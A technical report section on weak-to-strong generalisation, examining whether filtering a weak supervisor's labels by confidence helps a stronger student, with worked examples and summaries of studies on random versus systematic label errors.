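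### When removing random errors still pays

Removing random errors helps when the student has too few labels to average them out. In the same example, the labels for animals other than white dogs are equivalent, under the 1/(1 − 2r)² rule, to about 2,700 correct labels before filtering and 3,580 after it, even though the filter discards more than half of them. A student that was short of data would learn more from the filtered labels, although it would still get the white dogs wrong.

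Higher purity doesn't guarantee this benefit, because a strict filter can lose more information by discarding labels than it gains by removing errors. The table applies the rule to 10,000 labels with 30% random errors and several hypothetical filters.

| Labels kept | Error rate after filtering | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no filter) | 30% | 1,600 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 1,800 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 3,200 |
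| 1,000 | 2% | 920 |

The filter that keeps 1,000 labels produces the cleanest but least useful training set. Burns and colleagues' filters kept between 5% and 20% of the examples in each class, so the size of the original dataset matters a great deal. Keeping 5% of millions of weak labels may leave plenty to train on, but with only a few thousand, a strict cutoff may leave the student worse off than no filter.

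Weighting the labels can recover some of the information that a filter discards. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 labels are confident and have 20% random errors, and the other 5,000 are less confident and have 40%. Keeping only the confident half is equivalent to having 1,800 correct labels. The other half is equivalent to only 200, but a student that weights each label in proportion to 1 − 2r, where r is the label's error rate, can use both halves, for a total of 2,000. Guo and Yang's variant similarly keeps every answer and weights it by its score. This requires scores that match the actual error rates, and a confident systematic error would receive a high weight.

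A pretrained student may need few labels to learn which task it is supposed to do, so random errors can stop mattering after fewer labels than they would for a model trained from scratch. But a large dataset can still contain few examples of a particular kind. If only five labels cover some rare animal and each has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, a student that follows the majority has a 16% chance of learning the wrong answer for that animal. A filter that removed only wrong labels would lower that risk, but one that left a single label with the same 30% chance of error would raise it to 30%.

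## Experiments with artificially constructed errors

If the theory is right, a student with enough data averages out random errors and copies the systematic ones it can learn. A direct test is to construct both kinds of error, give every set of labels the same accuracy, and compare the students trained on them. Burns and colleagues report three such experiments in an appendix to their paper.

### Errors that the student can simulate

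The first experiment used SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and one medium-sized language model. Burns and colleagues ran each question through the model, recorded the model's internal representation of it (a long list of numbers), and trained linear probes that used only the first k numbers. A probe that uses more of the list can exactly match one that uses less by giving zero weight to the extra numbers. A student that uses the whole list can therefore reproduce every mistake of a supervisor that uses only part of it, which means, in Li and Cai's terms, that the student can express all of the supervisor's error.

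Each supervisor trained on 10,000 questions with correct labels and then produced hard labels for another 13,000. The students trained on three versions of these labels.

1. In the first version, the labels came straight from the supervisor, so the student could simulate all the errors.
2. In the second, Burns and colleagues took the correct labels and flipped randomly chosen ones until the accuracy matched the supervisor's. Nothing in a question could predict these errors.
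3. In the third, they took the labels of a supervisor that saw the first 300 numbers and added various amounts of random flipping.

They plotted the results as curves without listing the values, but the directions are clear. On the first version, the student did not improve much on its supervisor. On the second, it was much more accurate than its labels. On the third, its accuracy ended up close to the 300-number supervisor's, so it removed the added flips but kept that supervisor's own mistakes.

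Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions, a perfect student agrees with it on 70% and an exact copy agrees on 100%. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means the student has reproduced some of the supervisor's mistakes. In the first version, agreement was well above the supervisor's accuracy but below 100%. Burns and colleagues attribute the gap below 100% to limited data and light regularisation.

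The third version suggests that adding random noise cannot keep a student from learning a systematic error. Burns and colleagues saw something similar when they added random noise to ordinary weak labels. The students imitated the supervisor less closely early in training, but they ended up no more accurate.

### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

The second experiment covered more kinds of error. For several language datasets, Burns and colleagues made six sets of weak labels, each with the same error rate as a real weak model. Five of the sets started from the correct labels and differed only in which labels were flipped.

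| Label set | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | The ones that the small model got wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompts | The questions with the most characters |
| Shortest prompts | The questions with the fewest characters |
| Strong model unconfident | The questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident |
| Strong model confidently correct | The questions that the strong ceiling model got right with the most confidence |

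The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between the six label sets, although all were equally accurate. Students generalised well from some types of error, including random flips. The structure of the errors also affected how well different training methods worked.

The sets based on length contain an unusually harsh kind of systematic error. If 30% of the labels are wrong and they all belong to the longest questions, every label above a certain length is reversed. A student can fit such labels perfectly by answering short questions correctly and giving the opposite of the correct answer to long ones. Unlike the label "cat" on every white animal, the reversed labels carry information about the correct answer, but they are always wrong.

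Burns and colleagues also tracked agreement during training on three of the datasets. When the errors came from a real weak model, the student often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. This overfitting happened much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts. When labels were flipped at random, the student often kept improving throughout, because it learned the signal in the labels but not the errors.

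The paper's main experiments showed the same pattern of improvement followed by imitation. On the language datasets, stopping when the student was most accurate, judged by correct labels, raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. This is not a usable method because it requires the correct labels, but it shows how much the later part of training can lower the PGR. The gain also fits the theoretical result that a student does best at an intermediate point.

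In the main experiments, Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, which runs against the idea that a more capable student copies more of its supervisor's errors. They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. They doubt that this would hold for models far more capable than people, which may be very good at predicting human judgements.

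### Writing the weak label into the prompt

In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues made the weak supervisor very easy to imitate by stating its label in every prompt, for example, "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor on every question by repeating that label.

With ordinary training, the average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, an added term in the training objective that rewards the student for its own confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels, the average PGR was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 originally. Results with the confidence loss varied widely across tasks (the reported spread was ±0.108), and on several tasks it still produced a meaningful improvement.

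This comparison is cleaner than the one between the six label sets because the labels contained the same mistakes as in the original tasks, and only the ease of predicting them changed. That change removed almost all of the student's improvement over its supervisor.

None of the three experiments applied a confidence threshold, so they show what students do when trained on all the labels. A threshold would probably not have helped much in the third one, because the rule "repeat the label in the prompt" fits every weak label, including those that pass a filter. Even if a filter removed every mistake, repeating the label and answering correctly would work equally well on the remaining training data. At test time, a student that had learned to repeat would copy the supervisor's mistakes, including those a filter would have caught.

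### What score does a flipped label get?

Adding a confidence threshold to these experiments requires a score for every label. A real weak supervisor produces a score with each label, but a random flip happens afterward and has no connection to any supervisor's confidence. The experimenter therefore has to choose a score for the flipped label, and that choice can determine the result.

Suppose an experimenter has 10,000 correct labels and a model that gives the right answer to every question, assigning it a probability of 0.95 on half the questions and 0.65 on the other half. The experimenter flips 3,000 labels at random and keeps every label that scores at least 0.9. The table compares three ways to score the flipped labels.

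| Score of a flipped label | Labels kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| The score that the example had before the flip | 5,000 | 30% |
| The model's probability for the flipped label (0.05 or 0.35) | 3,500 | 0% |
| 0.95, chosen by the experimenter | 6,500 | 46% |

The filter is useless in the first row, perfect in the second and harmful in the third, although the labels are identical in all three. The first row corresponds to the animal shelter volunteer's slips of the hand. The second is unrealistic because a weak supervisor normally gives its most probable answer, so it would never score a yes-or-no label at 0.05. In the third, the experimenter has simply assumed that the supervisor is confident when it is wrong.

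Two of Burns and colleagues' six label sets involve the strong ceiling model's confidence. A filter based on that confidence would remove the errors in the "unconfident" set first and those in the "confidently correct" set last. But the ceiling model was trained on correct labels, so its confidence can't substitute for a weak supervisor's.

In *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020) built noisy datasets with a score for every label and solved the same problem in three ways.

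- **Artificial data.** They generated points in three concentric circles and chose the probability of a wrong label at each point themselves. The score could therefore be the true probability that the label was right. To imitate imperfect scores, they added random noise.
- **Image datasets.** They trained a classifier on a small set of correct labels, calibrated it, and used its most probable answer as the label and the probability as the score. This is close to how a weak supervisor works.
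- **Clothing photographs from the web.** The labels came from the text around each picture, so they had no scores. A separate classifier, trained on correct labels, supplied the probability of each existing label.

The first method can't produce a confident systematic error, because a label that is usually wrong for its kind of input gets a low score and a filter would remove it. Adding random noise to the scores makes them less accurate, but not consistently too high for one kind of input. Experiments with such scores therefore test a filter under favourable conditions. The second method allows confident errors, because its calibration holds only on average.

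### Selection methods that weaken on realistic noise

Research on noisy labels has already encountered the difference between random flips and errors that depend on the input. Many of its methods select examples by the student's loss rather than a supervisor's confidence. A neural network tends to learn common patterns before it memorises exceptions. A randomly flipped label is an exception, so the network's loss on it stays high for a while, and the examples with small losses mostly have correct labels. In Co-teaching, a popular method, two networks train side by side and each selects small-loss examples for the other.

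This reasoning can fail when the errors form a pattern, because the network may learn them early and give them small losses too. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, found that small-loss selection works well only when the noise does not depend on the input. They tested several methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary training reached 74.1% accuracy when 60% of the labels were random flips, but 44.6% when 60% were wrong in a way that depended on the image.

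The table gives the accuracy of three methods on CIFAR-10 with input-dependent errors.

| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.2% | 75.2% | 44.6% |
| Co-teaching | 88.7% | 69.5% | 34.6% |
| Sample sieve | 89.5% | 82.8% | 79.7% |

Co-teaching helped slightly at the lowest error rate and did worse than ordinary training at the other two. The sample sieve, Cheng and colleagues' own method, adds a term to the loss that encourages confident predictions, which makes it harder for the network to fit wrong labels. It then drops an example if the loss on its given label is higher than the average loss over all possible labels. With two classes, it drops every example whose label the network considers less than 50% likely.

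Under certain conditions, the sieve is guaranteed to separate correct labels from wrong ones perfectly. One condition is that, for every input, the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one. The supervisor that calls 90% of white dogs cats violates this condition, so the guarantee does not cover the kind of error that matters most in this report.

Small-loss selection can also leave a network with few examples from the region where it most needs them. In one of Berthon and colleagues' examples with concentric circles, 40% of the labels were wrong on average, but most of the errors were in the upper part of the picture. After ten rounds of training, the half of the points with the smallest losses had cleaner labels but came mainly from the lower part. A confidence threshold would have a similar effect if the supervisor's scores were lower for difficult kinds of input.

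Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Prior Guided Robust Model Learning to Suppress Noisy Labels*, note that a difficult example with a correct label can have the same high loss as an easy one with a wrong label, so a loss cutoff discards useful examples along with the mistakes. Their method tries to tell the two apart using the probability that the network gave each label throughout training. It reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the labels were swapped between similar categories, such as deer and horses, and about 88% when 40% were wrong in a way that depended on the input. They call input-dependent noise a new challenge that "would introduce many hard confident samples".

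Selection can still help with some input-dependent noise, however. Chen and colleagues found that Co-teaching beat ordinary training by three points at a 40% error rate (78.7% against 75.7%). In Cheng and colleagues' results, it lost by almost six points. The two papers generated their noise differently, so knowing that errors depend on the input is not enough to predict whether selection will help. It also matters how concentrated the errors are and how easily the network learns them.

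### Random flips compared with realistic errors

Gu and colleagues compared model-made and random label errors at the same error rate. They paired each of their datasets of model-made labels with a version that had the same share of labels flipped at random, then ran ordinary training and four noisy-label methods on both. On two yes-or-no tasks, most methods did worse with the model-made errors. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, most did better with the model-made errors, and on CIFAR-10 the results were mixed.

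Their explanation is that models make mistakes on ambiguous examples. In a yes-or-no task, these lie near the boundary between the two classes, where correct labels matter most for the student. With 100 categories, a model tends to confuse similar ones, such as two kinds of mammal, which does less damage than labelling a mammal as a vehicle. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the noisy-label methods also usually gained less over ordinary training with model-made errors than with random flips.

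Xu and colleagues made the same comparison for medical images. The labels came from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. Each student trained on a small number of expert labels plus either the BiomedCLIP labels or correct labels with the same share flipped at random. The table gives the results with 100 expert labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Error rate | BiomedCLIP's labels | Random flips |
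|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue, yes or no (50,000 weak labels) | 27.2% | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses (5,000 weak labels) | 20.5% | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 findings (5,000 weak labels) | 28.3% | 0.619 | 0.575 |

On the tissue images, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels ended up at about its own level of 0.84, regardless of how many expert labels they had. Students trained on randomly flipped labels did far better, which is strong evidence that the structure of the errors matters as well as their number. But this isn't a weak-to-strong experiment, because BiomedCLIP has about 400 million parameters and the usual student had 8 million.

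The random flips also hurt accuracy. By the 1/(1 − 2r)² rule, 50,000 labels with 27.2% flips should be worth about 10,400 correct ones. With only ten expert labels, the students trained on the flips scored 0.946. Students trained only on correct labels scored 0.936 with 1,000 of them and 0.970 with 5,000. The 50,000 noisy labels were therefore worth between 1,000 and 5,000 correct ones, so a real network averaged out the noise less efficiently than the rule predicts.

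The result reversed on the chest X-rays because each finding is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 X-rays show a certain finding. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 360 correct positives and creates about 2,690 false ones, so 88% of the positive labels are wrong. BiomedCLIP only sorted the X-rays into normal and abnormal, but that rough distinction still gave some information about most of the findings. Two sets of labels with the same error rate can therefore contain very different amounts of information, even before a student learns any pattern in the errors. A filtering experiment would avoid this complication by using a yes-or-no task in which both answers are equally common.

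Benchmarks from the past two years have moved towards errors with a known or realistic source, but random flips remain common. For example, *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) tests a method on five text datasets with three kinds of constructed noise. The input-dependent kind changes a label to whichever other class a model predicts is most likely. Two of the datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, have only positive and negative classes, so on these the noise differs from random flipping only if the input also determines which labels change.

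*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) uses labeling mistakes made by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. The model assigned items to categories based on their text, such as history books to 12 subjects. Between 25% and 58% of its labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The benchmark applied the same error rate to every other kind of noise, so the language model's mistakes can be compared with artificial ones at equal accuracy.

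The benchmark by Islam and colleagues controls the cause of the errors. It degrades an input, for example by blurring a photograph, and has a pool of classifiers label the result. An optional setting keeps only the inputs that every classifier got right before the damage, so the damage must have caused any mistakes. Across 90 combinations of dataset, type of damage and severity, Islam and colleagues found settings where Co-teaching and DivideMix, which treats high-loss examples as unlabelled, failed in ways that they did not when imperfect classifiers produced errors at similar rates. The benchmark also stores every classifier's probabilities, which provide a natural confidence score for each label.

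### An experiment that would answer the question

The experiments above vary the structure of the errors or select among the labels, but none varies structure, confidence and filtering independently. Xu and colleagues come closest. They compared structured errors with random flips, and they also applied a confidence filter to BiomedCLIP's labels for the tissue images. But the comparison used the unfiltered labels, so it does not show whether the filter would have helped more with one kind of error than the other.

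A direct test would cross error type (predictable or unpredictable) with confidence (low or high), and train students with and without a filter in each case. For example, every condition could use the same 10,000 questions from a balanced yes-or-no dataset, with 3,000 of them labeled incorrectly.

- For predictable errors, choose a topic that covers a third of the questions and give wrong labels to 90% of them.
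- For unpredictable errors, choose 3,000 questions at random.
- For low confidence, assign scores so that a cutoff that keeps half of the data keeps only 10% of the wrong labels.
- For high confidence, draw the scores of wrong and correct labels from the same distribution, so that the cutoff keeps half of each.

Before training any students, the experimenter should check that a probe on the student's features can predict which labels are wrong in the first condition but not in the second. Otherwise, the errors meant to be predictable might not be predictable from the student's features.

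The filter keeps 5,000 labels. The students without a filter should therefore train on a random 5,000 of the original labels, so that a difference in the amount of data can't explain the results. The theory of averaging suggests the following outcomes.

| Errors | Confidence | Wrong labels, no filter | Wrong labels, filter | Expected effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | Low | 1,500 | 300 | Helps if the student is short of data |
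| Unpredictable | High | 1,500 | 1,500 | None |
| Predictable | Low | 1,500 | 300 | Uncertain |
| Predictable | High | 1,500 | 1,500 | None, and the student copies the errors |

In the third row, the filter lowers the overall error rate from 30% to 6%, but wrong labels still outnumber correct ones on the mislabelled topic. That topic started with only about 333 correct labels, and about 224 of them pass the cutoff, along with 300 wrong ones. A student that followed the majority would still get the topic wrong. A pretrained student might not, because the wrong labels would now be few and nearly balanced by correct ones, so its existing knowledge could determine which labels it follows. The experiment should therefore report accuracy on the mislabelled topic separately from accuracy on everything else.

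It would also help to train one more student in each condition on the same 5,000 retained questions, with all the labels corrected. Filtering changes both which questions the student sees and how many of their labels are right, and this student would isolate the first effect. If it did poorly on the mislabelled topic, the cause would be a lack of examples, which more accurate labels would not fix.

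Because the experimenter assigns the scores, this design fixes the purity of the retained set. It can show how students respond to that set, but not how often real supervisors are confident in their mistakes. A second version should therefore use supervisors that produce their own scores. Islam and colleagues' benchmark would be a good starting point, since an experimenter could look for types of damage that cause confident mistakes and types that cause hesitant ones, then match the two for accuracy. Both versions would need students of several sizes, because size can affect how many mistakes a student copies.

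## How thresholding performs on the errors weak models really make

Labels from a real weak supervisor show how often high confidence and systematic error occur together in practice. A constructed experiment can't show this, because the researcher chooses which labels are wrong and how confident they look.

### How much students copy from a real supervisor

On a yes-or-no task, you can work out how many of the supervisor's mistakes a student repeats if you know the supervisor's accuracy, the student's accuracy and how often the two agree.

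share of questions both get wrong = (1 + agreement − supervisor's accuracy − student's accuracy) / 2

If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, the student is right on 80%, and they agree on 80%, both are wrong on 15%. The student has therefore repeated half of the supervisor's mistakes, even though it is more accurate.

Burns and colleagues found that, on language tasks, chess puzzles and chat preferences, agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This was true of students of every size, although larger ones repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on the questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

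The drop in accuracy late in training is evidence that real supervisors make systematic errors. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy often started to fall well before the student had seen every example once. The student can hardly have been memorising individual wrong labels, since it had not yet seen any example twice. It was more likely learning a pattern in the wrong labels and applying it to the test questions.

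On language tasks, students lost 15 points of PGR by training past their peak. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels recovered only about 5 of those points. On chat preferences, the total loss was about 5 points.

### Filtering to the most confident labels

In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues trained students on only the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class. Filtering helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached roughly 70% to 80%. The pattern was the same for language tasks and chess. Burns and colleagues did not fully tune the method, so a better cutoff might have helped more.

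One explanation is that a better supervisor guesses less often, so confident mistakes make up a larger share of its errors. Suppose two supervisors each get 15% of examples wrong with high confidence. The first also guesses wrongly on another 25%, and the second on another 5%. If a filter keeps 60% of correct labels, 20% of wrong guesses and 80% of confident errors, it lowers the first supervisor's error rate from 40% to 32% but raises the second's from 20% to 21%.

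Tan and colleagues found a similar shift when they compared nine Qwen and Llama models on science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but about as many, or slightly more, errors that they repeated every time. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the total. Unlike weak supervisors, these models had not been trained on the task.

Burns and colleagues' weak labels were well calibrated, and filtering cannot raise a calibrated supervisor's error rate, so the second supervisor in the example doesn't match theirs. The labels their filter kept were therefore probably cleaner than the full set. If confident errors explain the result, the more likely reason is that the filter mostly removed random errors, which the student would have averaged out anyway, and the few errors that remained could still have followed a pattern. Removing random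 errors would matter more at 60% accuracy, where each label carries very little information.

A simpler explanation is that the filter discards too much data. The (1 − 2r)² rule for random errors gives how accurate the retained labels must be to make up for the discarded ones.

| Supervisor's accuracy | Accuracy needed if the filter keeps 5% | If it keeps 20% | If it keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
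| 60% | 95% | 72% | 64% |
| 70% | Impossible | 95% | 78% |
| 80% | Impossible | Impossible | 92% |

"Impossible" means that even a perfectly clean retained set would be less useful than all of the weak labels together. A filter that keeps 20% of the labels reaches that point at a supervisor accuracy of about 72%, close to where Burns and colleagues saw the benefit end. Lost data alone could therefore produce their result, even if the supervisor made no confident errors. The rule may make filters look worse than they are, because it assumes that the student is short of data and that it averages out noise efficiently. The first assumption may not hold for a pretrained model, and the medical-image experiments suggested that real networks average out noise less well than the rule predicts.

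The retained examples may also lack variety, since the questions a small model finds easiest could resemble each other. A student trained only on them would see little of the rest of the task.

Training another student on an equally small random sample of weak labels would separate the effect of cleaner labels from the effect of less data. Burns and colleagues' short account of the test doesn't mention such a student. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) made this comparison on multiple-choice questions. Students trained on the supervisor's most confident labels scored within half a point of those trained on randomly chosen labels, while selecting labels with a learned score worked better. Both groups of students had the same amount of data, so lost data can't explain why they scored so similarly.

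### Filtering by answers to reworded questions

Guo and Yang had more success with a different score and a looser cutoff. They kept the half of the questions on which the supervisor's answers varied least when the options or wording changed. On all four of their datasets, the weak labels became less accurate as this variation, measured by entropy, increased.

The filtered students also had more training examples, because each retained question appeared once for every version the supervisor had answered, while the unfiltered students saw each question once. Guo and Yang therefore trained another set of students on a sample of the filtered data the same size as the original dataset. The table shows accuracy for five of their 16 combinations of dataset and models.

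| Dataset and models | Supervisor | No filter | Filter, same size | Filter, all versions | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Llama2-7B to Llama3-8B | 80.1% | 78.6% | 84.1% | 86.1% | 89.1% |
| HellaSwag, Llama2-7B to Llama2-13B | 80.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| MMLU, Llama2-7B to Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 59.4% |
| MMLU, Llama2-7B to Llama2-13B | 40.4% | 44.4% | 44.6% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
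| ETHICS, Llama2-7B to Llama3-8B | 79.0% | 60.5% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 86.5% |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a sentence, MMLU tests broad school and professional knowledge, and ETHICS tests whether a model can judge if an action is acceptable. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and no student scored above 13% on it.

The filter with all versions beat ordinary training in 14 of the 16 combinations, tied in one and lost in one. Its clearest gain on HellaSwag was from 78.6% to 86.1%, and its one loss was on MMLU, from 50.9% to 45.8%. With the same number of examples, the filter added an average of about 15 points on ETHICS but only about one across the other three datasets.

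The ETHICS gains are large partly because ordinary training went badly there. In all four pairings, the unfiltered student finished 6 to 23 points below its own supervisor. The filter closed most of this gap, but in two pairings the student trained on all versions was still less accurate than its supervisor.

The number of training examples also mattered about as much as the filter. On MMLU, training on all versions of the questions instead of the smaller sample raised the Llama2-13B student's accuracy by more than five points and lowered the Mistral student's by about five. Even the smaller sample contained reordered questions that the unfiltered students never saw. The main comparisons don't include a student trained on reordered questions without the filter, so they don't show how much of the gain came from reordering.

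These results differ from those of Burns and colleagues, whose filter no longer helped a supervisor that was 80% accurate. The cutoff may be part of the reason. In the table of break-even accuracies, a supervisor with 80% accuracy cannot benefit from a filter that keeps a fifth of the labels, but can benefit from one that keeps half if 92% of them are correct. This is only a rough guide, because the rule assumes two options and HellaSwag has four. The two studies also used different scores, and Guo and Yang's score can detect a kind of error that a single probability misses.

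### The systematic error that reordering exposes

Some language models favour an answer because of its position. A supervisor that always chose option A would make a systematic error, and could assign "A" a high probability every time. But reordering the options changes which answer is labelled A. Across all the orders of four options, the supervisor would choose each answer equally often, so the entropy of its answers would reach its maximum of about 1.39 and the filter would remove the question.

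*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured this effect on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered 48 of the questions 50 times each in the original order and in two random orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models chose "D" about 15–16% of the time, although it was correct for a quarter of the questions. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the options moved, but the sample was small and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

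If the same prompt is repeated, a model's preference for an answer position can show up as agreement among its answers. Changing the order of the options reveals the preference, so Guo and Yang's score is better suited to this kind of error than repeated sampling. The score is less informative for yes-or-no questions, which have only two possible orders.

Neither method can catch an error that the supervisor makes consistently. If a supervisor has learned that a whale is a fish, it will choose "fish" whatever the order of the options or the wording, and the filter will keep the label. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their method may work less well if the supervisor is consistently wrong.

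Some confident errors do depend on the prompt, however. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly on repeated attempts, then asked them again after a short preamble, such as one imitating a child who needed help with a school project or one describing two students taking a test. The model then got some of the questions wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those wrong answers passed the certainty cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

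Llama 3.1 8B answered a set of trivia questions under two different preambles. About 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under at least one preamble did so under both. Random selections of wrong answers overlapped by only about 4%, so the overlap is greater than chance. But most of the confident errors appeared under only one preamble, which suggests that varying the framing, as well as the wording, could expose many of them.

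Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested whether confident errors are more fragile than correct answers. The test added small random changes to each question's numerical representation and measured how much a model's internal activations moved. Confident errors were not clearly more sensitive than confident correct answers, either to these changes or to rewriting the questions. However, the errors came from one model and the measurements from three others, so this is only weak evidence about how a supervisor's own answers would behave.

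### How often models are confidently wrong

In the same study, Okutomi had GPT-4.1 mini answer 532 yes-or-no factual questions from 11 subject areas and give a probability that each answer was right. The model got 36% of the questions wrong, and on 21% of all questions it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. A filter with a cutoff of 0.8 would therefore keep about 58% of its mistakes. Okutomi wrote the questions and assigned the correct answers alone, so a few of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the test.

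Letting the model decline questions reduced these confident mistakes from 21% to 3% of all questions. But the model then answered only 43% of the questions, and about a quarter of those answers were still wrong.

Agreement across repeated answers has a similar weakness. Ding analysed 265,000 answers to questions from GPQA and a mathematics competition, which 53 graduate students had collected from the GPT-4.1 models with 50 samples per question. The table shows the effect on GPQA of keeping only the questions on which at least 80% of the samples agreed. The last two columns are approximate because they are derived from the published rates.

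| Model | Right before filtering | Questions kept | Right after filtering | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 63% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 76% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 73% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 83% | 71% |

The filter improved the labels in every row, but it helped least with the full-size GPT-4.1, whose repeated answers agreed most often but were no more accurate than the mini version's. The filter kept 71% of that model's wrong labels and raised accuracy by only four points. In a smaller test with three of Anthropic's Claude models, the largest also had the highest self-agreement but not the highest accuracy, and about 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

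Many of these errors recurred across students' experiments, even though the students wrote their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every experiment that included the question. Some GPQA questions may have ambiguous or incorrect official answers, which would make these figures too high. Agreement was a better signal on the mathematics competition for all three models, possibly because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and careless mistakes rarely lead to the same one. Most of the weak-to-strong experiments described so far use yes-or-no tasks, where all wrong answers to a question are the same.

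Supervisors in those experiments may judge their own answers more reliably than these models do. A typical weak supervisor has trained on correct labels for its exact task, which a language model labeling data from a prompt has not. Simhi and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions made more confident errors than their base versions. With one preamble, about a fifth of the base version of Mistral's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while a fifth of the instruction-following version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

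Calibration can also differ between labelling runs. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy well enough in one run to identify doubtful labels, but in another the model was too overconfident for this to work. A filter that works for one supervisor or task may therefore fail for another, and testing it requires some labels whose accuracy is known.

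### Errors that supervisor and student share

A student can sometimes correct a supervisor's mistake from what it learned in pretraining, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake itself. If it does, filtering out the wrong label may help little, because the student would give the same wrong answer without it.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the second, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for company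 and architecture.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had chosen the correct answer.

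Models can be confident in these shared errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of the three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Depending on the Claude model, both were wrong on 12 to 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of those, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. The excess over chance was clear for the two smaller Claude models and uncertain for the largest. When both models chose the same wrong option, each was highly consistent in its answers.

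Tan and colleagues reported much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all the smaller model's consistent errors, including those on questions the larger model answered correctly. A much stronger student may therefore be able to answer correctly many questions on which its supervisor is confidently wrong.

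Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how shared errors affect weak-to-strong training. They paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong models of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks. They measured similarity by how often the two models gave the same answer before training, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. The more similar the models were, the less the strong model gained, with a correlation of −0.85. After they controlled for the accuracy gap between the models, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity still mattered, but the accuracy gap explained much of the original relationship.

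They also looked at the questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the strong model could get right after training on correct labels. Weakly supervised students trained with the confidence loss, and without a filter on the supervisor's confidence, answered 72% of these correctly. Because the task was yes-or-no, they repeated the supervisor's mistakes on the other 28%. The result shows how many mistakes a student can correct without a filter, but not how many of the repeated mistakes the supervisor made with high confidence.

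## When the supervisor fails on hard examples

Some supervisors get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, and have low confidence on the hard ones. Confidence filtering works best on this kind of systematic error, but it removes the hard questions from the training set along with their wrong labels.

Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 yes-or-no questions. It gets 98% of the 6,000 easy ones right and guesses on the 4,000 hard ones, so half of the hard labels are wrong. A filter that keeps 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones leaves 5,800 labels. The error rate falls from 21% to 5%, but hard questions fall from 40% of the training data to 7%. Whether the filter helps depends on whether a student trained mostly on easy questions can answer hard ones.

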